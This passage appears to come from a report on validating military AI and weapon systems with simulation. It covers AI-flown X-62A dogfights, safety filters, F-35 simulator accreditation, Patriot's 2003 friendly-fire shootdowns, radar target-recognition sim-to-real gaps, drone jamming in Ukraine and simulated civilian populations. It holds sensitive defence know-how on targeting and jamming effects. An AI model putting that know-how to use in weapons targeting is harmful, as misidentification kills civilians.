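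In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a distance they would cover in just over a second if that was their closing speed.

Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the software at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but as with Waymo's successive releases, no single version built up a long record. Having a crew ready to take over also made it acceptable to fly software that might fail, a safeguard that an uncrewed fighter would not have.

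Officials declined to tell Defense News (2024) how often the software had beaten the human pilot. Hefron said the flights were meant to show that the team could test such software safely in air combat. They are good evidence that it could, and that software trained in simulation can control a real fighter, but much weaker evidence that the software would win a real fight.

### Enforcing flight rules

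The X-62A also has a safety trip system, a safeguard separate from the learned software. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said its design let the team fly software, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without safety problems.

A later project put the flight rules into a filter between the pilot's commands and the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests of a filter based on control barrier functions. Such a function, h, is positive while the aircraft is within a safety limit and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, the filter lets h shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

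dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose h is the jet's height above a floor it must not cross, and α is 0.1 per second. At 2,000 feet above the floor, the jet may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 500 feet it may descend at up to 50 feet per second, and at the floor it may not descend at all. The filter passes on any command that satisfies the rule and changes other commands just enough to satisfy it. A real jet needs a more complicated version, because its rate of descent takes time to change after the nose moves.

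In September 2024, the filter passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew these tests, so they don't show how the filter would work with an AI pilot. In principle, though, the filter works the same way whether a human or an AI issues the commands, and a developer could retrain the AI pilot without rewriting the filter's rules.

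The method needs a quantity that the aircraft can measure or estimate. Altitude and the distance to another aircraft qualify, but proportionality does not.

### Why the software worked in a real jet

The simulator modeled flight physics well. It used JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an F-16 moves in three directions and rotates about three axes. Pope and colleagues say that engineers generally consider JSBSim very accurate. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes dogfighting as a three-dimensional geometrical problem governed by the physical limits of aircraft and pilots. In the failure-rate formula, g(s) was probably close to f(s) for most of what the software had to do.

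The dogfight also involved only two aircraft. Their positions, speeds and orientations describe most of what matters, so a program can practise a large share of the possible situations. A street scene with twenty people has far more possibilities, many of which depend on what those people intend.

Where the simulator was wrong, the team could correct the software. Defense News reports that engineers learned to upload new versions quickly, sometimes while the jet was in the air.

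The flights also left out much of what is hard to simulate. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The F-16 pilot who opposed it in the 2023 dogfights was taking part in a planned test and had no reason to jam the X-62A or hide from it. The successful transfer from simulation therefore involved flying and manoeuvring far more than finding and identifying an enemy.

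DARPA has since started to work on what was missing. In July 2026, it announced that software was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). Engineers had automated the jet's sensors as well as its flight controls, and the pilot could take back control with a switch. The jet is one of a group of converted aircraft that DARPA will use in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). AIR concerns fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, which the 2024 survey describes as the main type of air combat today. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern war and whether people could trust it.

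### A simulator for defences that no range has

The F-35 is meant to survive against modern air defences, in which many radars and missile launchers work together. Test ranges can reproduce only a small part of such defences. The F-35 test programme had 16 emulators, devices that imitate enemy radar signals. It had to move 13 of them from Nevada to the California coast for four test missions in 2020.

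The alternative was the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits and fly a simulated F-35, which runs the jet's own software, against digital aircraft, radars and missiles. In its annual report for 2020, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, called the JSE the only adequate place to evaluate the F-35 other than combat against a comparably equipped enemy.

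Unlike the simulators used for driverless cars, the JSE can't run thousands of trials overnight, because human pilots fly it in real time. The test plan required 64 trials. Even if the F-35 had succeeded in all 64, and each had been an independent sample of real missions, testers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in less than about 5 per cent of real missions. For the 11 trials in which it defended against enemy aircraft, the bound would be 24 per cent. The JSE's advantage is that it includes dense air defences, so it raises q(s) in the formula above zero for situations that the ranges leave out.

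### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers first verify the simulator, checking that its software does what its designers specified. They then validate it by comparing it with reality. The last step is accreditation, an official acceptance that can come with limitations.

Suppose designers specify that a simulated enemy radar should detect the F-35 at 20 miles. Engineers run the model and get 20 miles, which verifies it. Then a pilot flies a real F-35 towards an emulator of that radar, which detects the jet at 26 miles. The model has failed validation, although it does what its designers specified. Engineers correct the model, but an error of one mile remains. The accrediting authority might accept this error for a trial in which the F-35 hunts cruise missiles, but reject it for one in which the F-35 attacks the radar.

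The F-35 team first checked the component models and then the system as a whole. In October 2022, the accreditation authority rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the F-35 chapter of DOT&E's annual report. By then the team was concentrating on whether the models interacted correctly, which needs a separate check because accurate models can produce a wrong result together. For example, if an accurate radar model passes the target's position to an accurate missile model five seconds too early, the simulated missile may hit a jet that would have escaped in reality.

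Much of the work is comparing data from simulated and real flights. GTRI, which helped the Navy with this analysis, notes that the real data are noisier. Analysts must therefore decide whether a difference comes from an error in the model or from chance variation in the test. DOT&E warned in 2020 that without data from real flights, the JSE might not represent the F-35 accurately and could give "misleading results" to commanders, buyers and Congress.

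More flights on the same ranges would not fully validate the JSE. The programme needed the simulator because it could not stage dense air defences in the open, so it had no real flights through such defences to compare with the full simulation. It could validate only the parts and smaller combinations of them, then infer that the whole was accurate enough. Even the test of a single radar may depend on an emulator, whose accuracy is limited by what its builders know about the enemy's equipment.

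### Nearly six years late

The programme planned to have the JSE running by the end of 2017. In its 2020 report, DOT&E attributed the delay to contractual and development problems. Some models still did not interact properly, and pandemic travel restrictions kept apart the teams that had to fix them. A year later, DOT&E reported that verification and validation were still delaying the trials, which had no official date. In 2022 the trials were estimated for August 2023, but DOT&E considered that date at risk because further checks would probably reveal new faults.

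On 1 September 2023, the programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations". According to DOT&E's report for that year, 65 deficiencies remained in the models of the F-35, the battlespace, and friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E assessed the programme's proposed workarounds, judged that the testing would be adequate, and allowed it to go ahead. The pilots then flew all 64 trials, 42 per cent of the mission trials in the whole test plan. In 11 they defended against aircraft, in 22 they defended against cruise missiles, and in 31 they combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. They finished on 21 September, according to Military Times (2023).

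The delay can be seen as evidence that the process was rigorous, because DOT&E and the test teams did not accept an unfinished simulator in 2020 just to meet the schedule. DOT&E's director later called the validation and accreditation process "thorough". But outsiders can't check whether any of the 65 deficiencies affected the results, because DOT&E's final report, issued in February 2024, is classified.

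The test also came so late that a bad result could hardly have stopped the Pentagon from buying the F-35, though it could still have led to new tactics or repairs. By the end of September 2023, the US services already had 628 F-35s, not counting those dedicated to development testing. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, after nearly thirteen years of production, as DOT&E noted in its next report.

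### Accreditation has to follow the software

The JSE's accreditation for the 2023 trials does not cover new versions of the F-35's software. Before the test teams can use the JSE to evaluate the next version, engineers have to integrate a new model of the jet and validate it again. They began this work in August 2024. DOT&E expected accreditation in fiscal 2026, but a year later its *F-35 Lightning II* gave a date of early fiscal 2027, more than two years after the work began.

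Repeating the process is reasonable, because updates can break things that used to work. In fiscal 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the new F-35 software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in much the same way. The aircraft can also change physically. DOT&E complained that none of the services had made new in-flight measurements of the F-35's visibility to radar since the initial tests. DOT&E wants these measurements to track the condition of the jet's stealth, but they would also matter for simulation. If the coating on real jets wears and the model still assumes a new coating, the simulated F-35 will be too hard to detect.

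The X-62A team could fly revised software within hours, while the JSE's new F-35 model needs years. Much of the difference arises because the X-62A team only had to show that the next flight would be safe with a pilot ready to take over, whereas the JSE team has to show that simulated results can stand in for combat that nobody can stage. A developer who wanted to field an AI pilot based on simulated combat would have to meet the JSE's standard, and could easily retrain the software several times before one accreditation was complete.

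Supporters can fairly reply that much of the work carries over, since the threat models and facilities already exist and other aircraft can use them. In the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*, the commander of the Air Force's operational test centre says the JSE has shown a "tremendous capability" to support the testing of future programmes. But each new aircraft or software version still needs its own validation. DOT&E reported that the F-35 programme had contracted for only one more model of the jet after the following year's release, and called this "unacceptable".

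Accreditation was slow even though the F-35 team could measure its own aircraft and fly it against radar emulators. A team validating a model of how civilians behave under attack could not run a comparable test.

### What a dogfight leaves out of the law

Soon after the AlphaDogfight final, Chatham House, a London policy institute, published *Rage Against the Algorithm* (Afina, 2020), which cautioned against reading too much into the result. Afina argued that the program had full information about its situation and had trained repeatedly under the rules of a limited simulation, whereas real combat brings bad weather and unpredictable opponents. She compared it with a Google Health program for detecting eye disease, which was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory but rejected over a fifth of the scans it received in practice because their quality was too low. She was mainly concerned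 about the law, because nothing in the trials indicated that the software could distinguish civilians from combatants, judge proportionality, or take precautions such as aborting an attack.

The X-62A flights have partly answered the first half of her argument, since software trained in simulation went on to fly a real jet. They don't affect the legal half. In the trials, the only other aircraft was the enemy, and the simulator gave the program its position, so the program never had to make the judgement that distinction requires. There were also no civilians in the scene, so it never had to assess proportionality.

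The organisers can reply that they never claimed to test compliance with the law. DeMay and colleagues list three questions the trials were meant to answer: whether software could learn to dogfight, whether DARPA could attract companies from outside the defence industry, and whether a competition would speed up development. None concerns lawful targeting. When the trials ended, DARPA (2020) described them as a foundation for testing the software on real aircraft and measuring pilots' trust in it.

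This reply is a fair defence of the trials, but it doesn't defend using them to argue that such software is ready for weapons. Afina was responding partly to a remark by DARPA's deputy director that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. A designer who uses them gets a program that is very good at attacking whatever the system has labelled as the enemy. Something else has to supply that label, and the result of the dogfight is no evidence that it will be correct.

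The same limit applies to the F-35 trials. DOT&E assesses full missions by lethality and survivability, and an aircraft could do well on both even if its pilot would misidentify a civilian airliner in a situation the trials did not include. Identifying aircraft correctly matters more as DARPA moves to combat beyond visual range, because the pilot can't see the other aircraft and must rely on sensors to decide whether it is an enemy.

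## Sensor failures: Patriot in 2003 and drones under jamming in Ukraine

Air defence crews also have to identify aircraft they can't see. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery mistook it for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies each track, and fires interceptors at hostile ones. The radar tracked the Tornado without difficulty, but the classification was wrong, and the signals and radio links that could have corrected it failed.

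### Why the software took a jet for a missile

The battery's main job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which threaten the crew because they steer towards a radar's signals. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the characteristics the software analysed. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known Iraqi threat. ZG710's flight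 profile met the broad criteria when the aircraft began its descent.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have prevented the mistake. It sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The battery sent a signal in Mode 4, an encrypted form, and ZG710 did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder replied to any signal during the mission. The airmen had set their switches correctly. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew probably did not know about the fault and had no reason to follow the RAF's procedure for returning with a broken IFF.

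Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. But the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, since a backup may fail with the main system when both share a power supply.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent more time teaching them to recognise generic threats than to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

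The crew also had little other information, because their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. It also suspected that the poor connection had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

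If that suspicion is right, one missing shipment caused two of the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that one battery in 20 lacks its data link and one in 20 lacks current codes. If the two problems are unrelated, one battery in 400 has both, but if the missing link causes the missing codes, one in 20 does. A tester who knew both rates but assumed the problems were unrelated would make the combination 20 times too rare in the simulation.

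Investigators disagreed mainly about what counted as a failure. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules among the contributory factors. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. A test oracle that checked only whether the crew followed procedure would have passed this engagement, but the simplest alternative, which checks the target against a scene file recording which aircraft are friendly, would have failed it.

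### A one-in-a-million error

Patriot batteries also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the war after classifying it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined these cases along with the system's successes. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

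During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, although 41,000 divided by nine is closer to 4,600. It also estimated that about 60 Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. The report does not show the calculation, but a simple version is

41,000 flights × 60 batteries = 2.46 million observations

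This count is too high in that most flights never came within range of most batteries, but too low in that a battery may classify the same aircraft many times while following it for several minutes.

Now suppose that each observation has a one-in-a-million chance of ending with a missile fired at a friendly aircraft:

expected errors = 2.46 million × 1/1,000,000 = 2.46

chance of at least one error = 1 − e^(−2.46) ≈ 91 per cent

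So an error that almost never happens on any one occasion becomes likely over a month of war. The result is close to the number of aircraft that Patriot shot down, which was two, but the count of observations is too rough to show that the real error rate was one in a million.

The error rate would have to be about 1 in 48 million to reduce the chance of even one such error in the whole war to 5 per cent. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 144 million independent observations without an error to show that the rate was that low. That many observations might be possible for software running alone in a simulator, but not in a test with a real crew.

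How far a crew should believe an alarm also depends on the mixture of friendly and hostile tracks. Neither the British summary nor the Board's report mentions an Iraqi attack with anti-radiation missiles. If there were none, every alarm for such a missile during the war was false, however good the software was. A crew that had practised mostly against simulated attacks would have learned to expect alarms to be real. The Board criticised the mismatch between Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, and the conditions in 2003, when crews faced a few missiles among many friendly aircraft.

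The one-in-a-million figure is an average across all sorties. A jet with a dead transponder, descending towards an isolated battery, was at much greater risk than one whose transponder worked. If one sortie in 1,000 had a dead transponder, there were about 41 such sorties in the war, and they may have faced nearly all of the danger. As with Waymo's school buses, testers would learn most by simulating those flights far more often than they occur.

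### What the Patriot tests had contained

Before the war, the Army ran the main operational test of PAC-3, the latest version of Patriot. The testers had only one flight mission simulator, which feeds artificial signals into real Patriot equipment, so they could test only one battery at a time. DOT&E described this limit in its 2004 report, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. It asked for one or two more simulators, so that a whole battalion could take part, and for tests during exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons.

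A test of several batteries could show what happens when they share a picture of the sky and when the connection breaks. But the battery that shot down ZG710 was operating mostly alone, so the single-battery test was realistic in that respect. To reproduce the accident, the testers would also have needed a battery without Mode 1 codes and friendly aircraft, at least one without a working transponder. DOT&E's report describes no such test.

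In 2005 DOT&E was still asking for the extra simulators. Its *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* recommends presenting Patriot with realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The first operational test to use two synchronised simulators was of a later software version, PDB-6.5, which the Army was still flight-testing in March 2010. DOT&E reported that PDB-6.5 performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others.

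The Defense Science Board notes that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had provided enough support for a lasting repair. The armed forces went to war with a weakness that realistic tests had already found. Finding it again in a simulator would not necessarily have changed that decision, although simulation might have shown officials what would follow when the signal failed near a Patriot battery.

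Supporters of simulation can reasonably cite the Patriot case, because every element of the accident was ordinary and a programmer could reproduce each one by changing a setting. DOT&E also saw the case as a reason to use simulation, and asked for more simulators. The Board, however, mainly recommended changes to the system and the way people used it, such as repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control. A simulation can test the effect of more operator control only if it includes the operators, who may treat a false alarm as real as readily as the software does.

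The duty of distinction does not protect a friendly warplane. But civilian air traffic controllers also use transponder signals to identify aircraft, and an airliner whose transponder had failed would, like ZG710, send no identifying signal.

### A measured gap between simulated and real radar images

The Patriot tests lacked some important situations. Even a simulator that includes the right situation can get the sensor signal wrong. Researchers could measure this part of the sim-to-real gap in radar images of military vehicles because they have real and simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles.

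The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many radar pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite into one picture. "Synthetic" refers to the antenna, which acts like a much larger one because it moves, not to simulation. SAR works at night and through cloud, but real images are expensive to collect. Researchers still rely on MSTAR, a set of real SAR images more than twenty years old. It shows tanks, other armoured vehicles, a military truck and a bulldozer.

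In 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, which pairs about 1,300 real radar images, some of them from MSTAR, with simulated copies. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the dataset's makers used photographs and notes from the original flights to position the doors, hatches and equipment of each computer model correctly. The radar's wavelength was about three centimetres, so even a small hatch could change the image. They also copied the radar's settings and the method of forming the picture. The remaining differences therefore came mostly from the simulation. Its ground was flat, empty and uniformly rough, without the slopes, rocks and plants of real ground, and its vehicles had no dents or dirt. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the grain and brightness of the background differ noticeably from the real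 images.

A neural network trained on real images recognised other real images almost perfectly, but one trained only on simulated images suffered what SAMPLE's makers call a "dramatic performance hit" on real ones. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, then tried several ways of making the learning more robust. A standard network got 64 per cent of the real images right. Adding random noise to the training images, together with other measures that stop a network from relying too heavily on small details, raised this to 91 per cent, and averaging several networks brought it close to 95.

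The best result fell from 91 per cent to 49 when another group made the test slightly harder. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) noticed that SAMPLE's makers had shifted each real image so that the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated copy. Nobody could do this in the field without already knowing what the vehicle was. The group undid the shift and added real images of other variants of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle.

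Camus and colleagues then made the task more realistic by training networks on simulated images of vehicle models from the internet, which differed from the real vehicles in details such as the angle of a turret or the position of a fuel barrel. A standard network recognised 24 per cent of the real vehicles, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten types. The researchers report that all the methods learned the simulated images well, so a developer without real images to test on would not have found the problem.

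### What domain randomisation recovers

Domain randomisation means varying the simulated conditions so widely that reality may fall within the range. The object detector that Habib and Petruzzelli cite learned from images varied in this way. For each radar image, Camus and his co-authors randomly changed the sharpness, the brightness and texture of the background, the sensor noise and the position of the vehicle. They also deleted some of the brightest points so that the network could not rely on any one of them. They combined this with adversarial training, which makes small changes to each image, chosen to confuse the network. With both techniques and a larger network, accuracy on real images rose to 75 per cent.

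Domain randomisation by itself added about 7 percentage points if the researchers had guessed the brightness of the real background well, and 25 if they had guessed badly. So it is most useful when the real conditions are unknown, provided that they lie within the chosen range.

Two later papers improved on these results. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, using the same vehicle models and learning method. MOCEM finds the shapes on a vehicle that dominate its radar reflection, while Salsa follows rays as they bounce off it. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated ground. In all the results below, the networks were trained only on simulated images and tested on real MSTAR images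 of the same ten types of vehicle.

| Year | Simulated training images | Correct on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MOCEM, standard network | 24% |
| 2022 | MOCEM, domain randomisation and adversarial training | 75% |
| 2025 | MOCEM, improved version of the 2022 method | 81% |
| 2025 | Salsa | 86% |
| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | 88% |
| 2026 | Salsa, no radar reflections between vehicle and ground | 78% |
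| 2026 | Salsa, nine kinds of rough ground | 87% |

Changing only the simulator changed the result by nearly six percentage points in 2025, although both simulators rest on similar physics. Combining them gave the best result, probably because they make partly different mistakes. This supports using a second simulator for testing as well.

The 2026 experiment shows that a large number of images does not make up for incomplete physics. Salsa can produce 21,600 images in about seven minutes. With that many images, the networks reached 78 per cent when the simulation left out radar reflections between vehicle and ground, and 86 per cent with the best simulated ground. The researchers needed real images to determine which simulated ground was best.

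They also tested the networks on new simulated images. The networks trained on all nine kinds of ground averaged about 94 per cent on the simulated test and about 87 per cent on the real one. Their failure rate on real images (f in the failure-rate formula) was therefore about 13 per cent, roughly twice the 6 per cent on simulated images (g). The simulated test underestimated the failure rate even though the researchers had distorted its images to imitate the gap between simulation and reality.

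Real training data also have gaps, which counts in favour of simulation. Camus and his co-authors trained a network on real images of one T-72 variant, and its accuracy for T-72s fell from 93 per cent to 72 per cent when they tested it on others. Their own network, trained only on simulated images, recognised 77 per cent of the real T-72s. The two networks used different learning methods, which slightly biases the comparison towards simulation, but a developer with a few real images of one tank may well do better to add simulated ones.

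These results warrant some caution. The lead researchers on all three later papers work for Scalian, which develops both simulators, and the French defence ministry funded the 2025 and 2026 work. As far as the researchers know, the MSTAR vehicles all stood in the same field, so even the test on real images covers little variety. The 2025 paper reports similar results from a trial with different vehicles, another radar and test images the team had never seen, but gives no figures.

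For the principle of distinction, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. In 2025, the most common confusion was between the T-72 and the T-62, which are both tanks, so an attacker who confused them would still be aiming at a military objective. A far more serious mistake could occur with a vehicle outside the ten types. Unless the developer adds a way to reject unfamiliar objects, a network with ten labels will assign one of them to a farmer's lorry, and eight of the ten are for armoured fighting vehicles. The accuracy figures don't measure this risk because the test contains no farmers' lorries.

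### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides use jammers, which transmit noise or false signals to block satellite positioning, drone controls and video links. Each army thus changes the signals that the other's weapons depend on, whereas rough ground stays the same even after a radar operator has learned to see through it.

Some weapons that had done well in peacetime trials did badly in Ukraine. In early 2022, the US Army chose a small reconnaissance drone made by Skydio, a Californian company, after a competition. Skydio also sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine, where jamming made some of them fly off course. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted to the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the drone had not been very successful at the front.

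Jamming could also change faster than a normal test programme could adapt. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told a US House subcommittee in 2024 that when Ukraine first used Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite positioning, about 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, 6 per cent did. A simulation based on the early jamming would by then have overstated the hit rate by a factor of nearly twelve.

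### Why testing one failure at a time is not enough

The simplest way to simulate jamming is to switch off one sensor and see how the system copes. But engineers design backups for exactly that case. Imagine a drone with satellite positioning, a video link to its operator, and a stored map that it compares with the view from its camera. A tester disables each in turn:

- Without satellite positioning, the drone finds its way by comparing the camera view with the map.
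- Without the video link, it flies home by satellite positioning.
- With an outdated map, it relies on satellite positioning, and the operator can see on the video that something is wrong.

The drone passes every test, but at the front one jammer may block both satellite positioning and the video link, and shelling in the same area may have destroyed the buildings on the map. The drone then has to navigate by comparing ruins with an outdated map. If it mistakes one street for another, neither satellite positioning nor an operator can correct the error. It could attack a house that matches its instructions but is in the wrong street.

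Linked failures also occur together much more often than their separate rates suggest. Suppose satellite positioning, the video link and the map each fail on one flight in ten. If the failures were independent, all three would occur together on one flight in 1,000. But if the same jammers cause every loss of positioning and video, and the map is wrong on half of the jammed flights, all three fail together on one flight in 20, which is fifty times as often.

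A simulator can easily test combinations of faults. Ten faults that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations, few enough to run all of them many times. This is a useful stress test and far cheaper than flying the drone into a real jammer. But the tester can't estimate how often each combination will occur without knowing what causes the faults.

It is therefore better to simulate the cause of a failure than its symptoms. A programmer can place a jammer on a simulated hill, set its power and frequency range, and calculate what each receiver on the drone would pick up, instead of just switching off the positioning receiver. The video might then fail a few seconds before the positioning, or return when the drone drops behind a ridge. Similarly, if Patriot's testers had removed the battery's communications equipment from the simulation and let everything that depended on it fail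 too, they might have noticed that the Mode 1 codes no longer arrived. When a benchmark offers settings for weather and positioning, as REBAR does for drones, testers still have to know which problems occur together in the field.

### Combat data and replay

Ukraine now has more information about such conditions than any peacetime test range could collect. In March 2026, it opened battlefield data to allies for training drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* claims that no other country had done this before. The data include millions of labelled video frames, according to the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data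 to allies to train AI models* reports that the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights and that the platform is updated continuously.

Britain signed an agreement for access to the database of Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs on 24 August 2026. According to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*, the data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, which capture objects including tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Britain is considering the data for decision support and target identification.

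Pictures from a real war should help with the problem that SAMPLE exposed. They show mud, smoke, damage and camouflage that a programmer might leave out, and developers can use them both to improve a simulator and to check its results. They are less useful for simulating jamming, which requires a record of the whole flight, including the strength of the radio signals, the drone's calculated and actual positions, and the moment each link failed. Video also tends to leave out the worst failures, because a drone that loses its link stops sending pictures, and if it crashes behind enemy lines, nobody recovers the recording on board. A database of received video will therefore contain too many successful flights unless someone also records the lost ones.

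Replaying complete records, where they exist, is a good way to narrow the sim-to-real gap. Engineers can feed the recorded signals of a failed flight into new software and check whether the failure recurs. In the formula, replay raises q(s) above zero for a situation that has occurred, and brings g(s) closer to f(s) because the signals are real. Engineers can't be as confident that an invented scene does both.

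A plain replay works only as long as the new software behaves like the old. Suppose the original drone flew straight on when the jamming began and lost its position after ten seconds, but the new software turns the drone left. From then on the recording no longer applies, because it contains only the signals along the old path. To calculate the missing signals, the engineers have to estimate where the jammer was and how strong it was. This is simulation again, but it starts from a real recording, which is much better than guesswork.

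An adversary can also respond to the new software. If drones that lose satellite positioning navigate by comparing camera images with a map, the enemy has a reason to blind the cameras, put up smoke or change the landmarks. Recordings of earlier flights will not show these countermeasures, because the enemy had no reason to use them then. If it takes eight weeks to collect the records, rebuild the simulation and release an update, and the enemy changes its jamming every six weeks, each update will have passed its tests against jamming that the enemy has already replaced.

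Developers can shorten the eight weeks and pay a separate team to invent the next kind of jamming before the enemy does. They can also date each test result and stop relying on it when reports from the front no longer match the simulation. By the time the first such report arrives, a reconnaissance drone may only have been lost, but a drone that chooses its own targets might already have hit the wrong house.

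## Civilian behaviour: simulated populations and the Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota around Kabul for eight hours before the military fired a missile at it. The missile hit its target, but the driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians. The military had misread what he was doing. A simulator can reproduce this kind of mistake only if its civilians do what real civilians do, including ordinary things that look suspicious from the air.

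Intelligence analysts call the regular movements and habits of people in a place their pattern of life, and use it to try to judge who someone is and what they are doing. Researchers can now simulate these patterns for whole cities.

### Building a simulated city

*The Patterns of Life Human Mobility Simulation* (Amiri, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a program developed by researchers at George Mason University, Emory University and elsewhere. The user starts with buildings and footpaths from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, sorts the buildings into homes and businesses, and divides them into flats and shops. The program then fills the city with agents, or simulated people, who have homes, jobs, friends and needs. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agents' needs determine what they do next, so nobody has to write a timetable for them. They go to work because they need money,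 to a restaurant because they are hungry, and to a recreational site to meet friends.

The researchers built the simulation because real data are scarce. GeoLife, which they call the largest and most widely used dataset of individual human movements, covers only 182 people, most of them for a few hours or even minutes. The program can simulate 100,000 agents for ten days in about nine hours of computing, after four hours of setup.

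Small programming choices can change how the whole population behaves. In the original version, many agents couldn't pay their rent at the start and kept changing jobs and homes, so the researchers now let agents reconsider both only once a day. They also made agents find the nearest restaurant by straight-line distance instead of distance along the streets, reasoning that people judge distance roughly too. That is reasonable in Atlanta, one of their test cities, but in a city under occupation, the nearest shop in a straight line might be an hour away through a checkpoint.

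To make the agents more realistic, developers fit the simulation to real data from travel surveys, phones or satellite positioning. According to *Synthetic Wastewater Epidemiology Data Generation using Patterns-of-Life Simulation* (2026), an extended version of the program does this with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm simulates the city with many settings, keeps those whose trip counts and spread of movement best match the real data, and varies them for the next round.

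Other teams use simpler agents. In *Towards Universal Urban Patterns-of-Life Simulation* (2026), three numbers per agent control how quickly its needs for food, company and errands grow. The researchers used this model to simulate two weekdays in seven US cities. *SF-LIFE* (2026), a simulated dataset for the San Francisco Bay Area, relies on a model that its makers say matches most US metropolitan areas with similarity scores typically above 0.80. The scores compare how often people visit each kind of destination, how many travel between districts, and how many trips each person makes.

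Those measures suit a traffic planner, but a simulated city could match all of them without including anyone who fills water containers at his office because the taps at home are unreliable. For testing a targeting system, including such a person may matter more than matching the total number of trips.

### Hiding anomalies in normal movement

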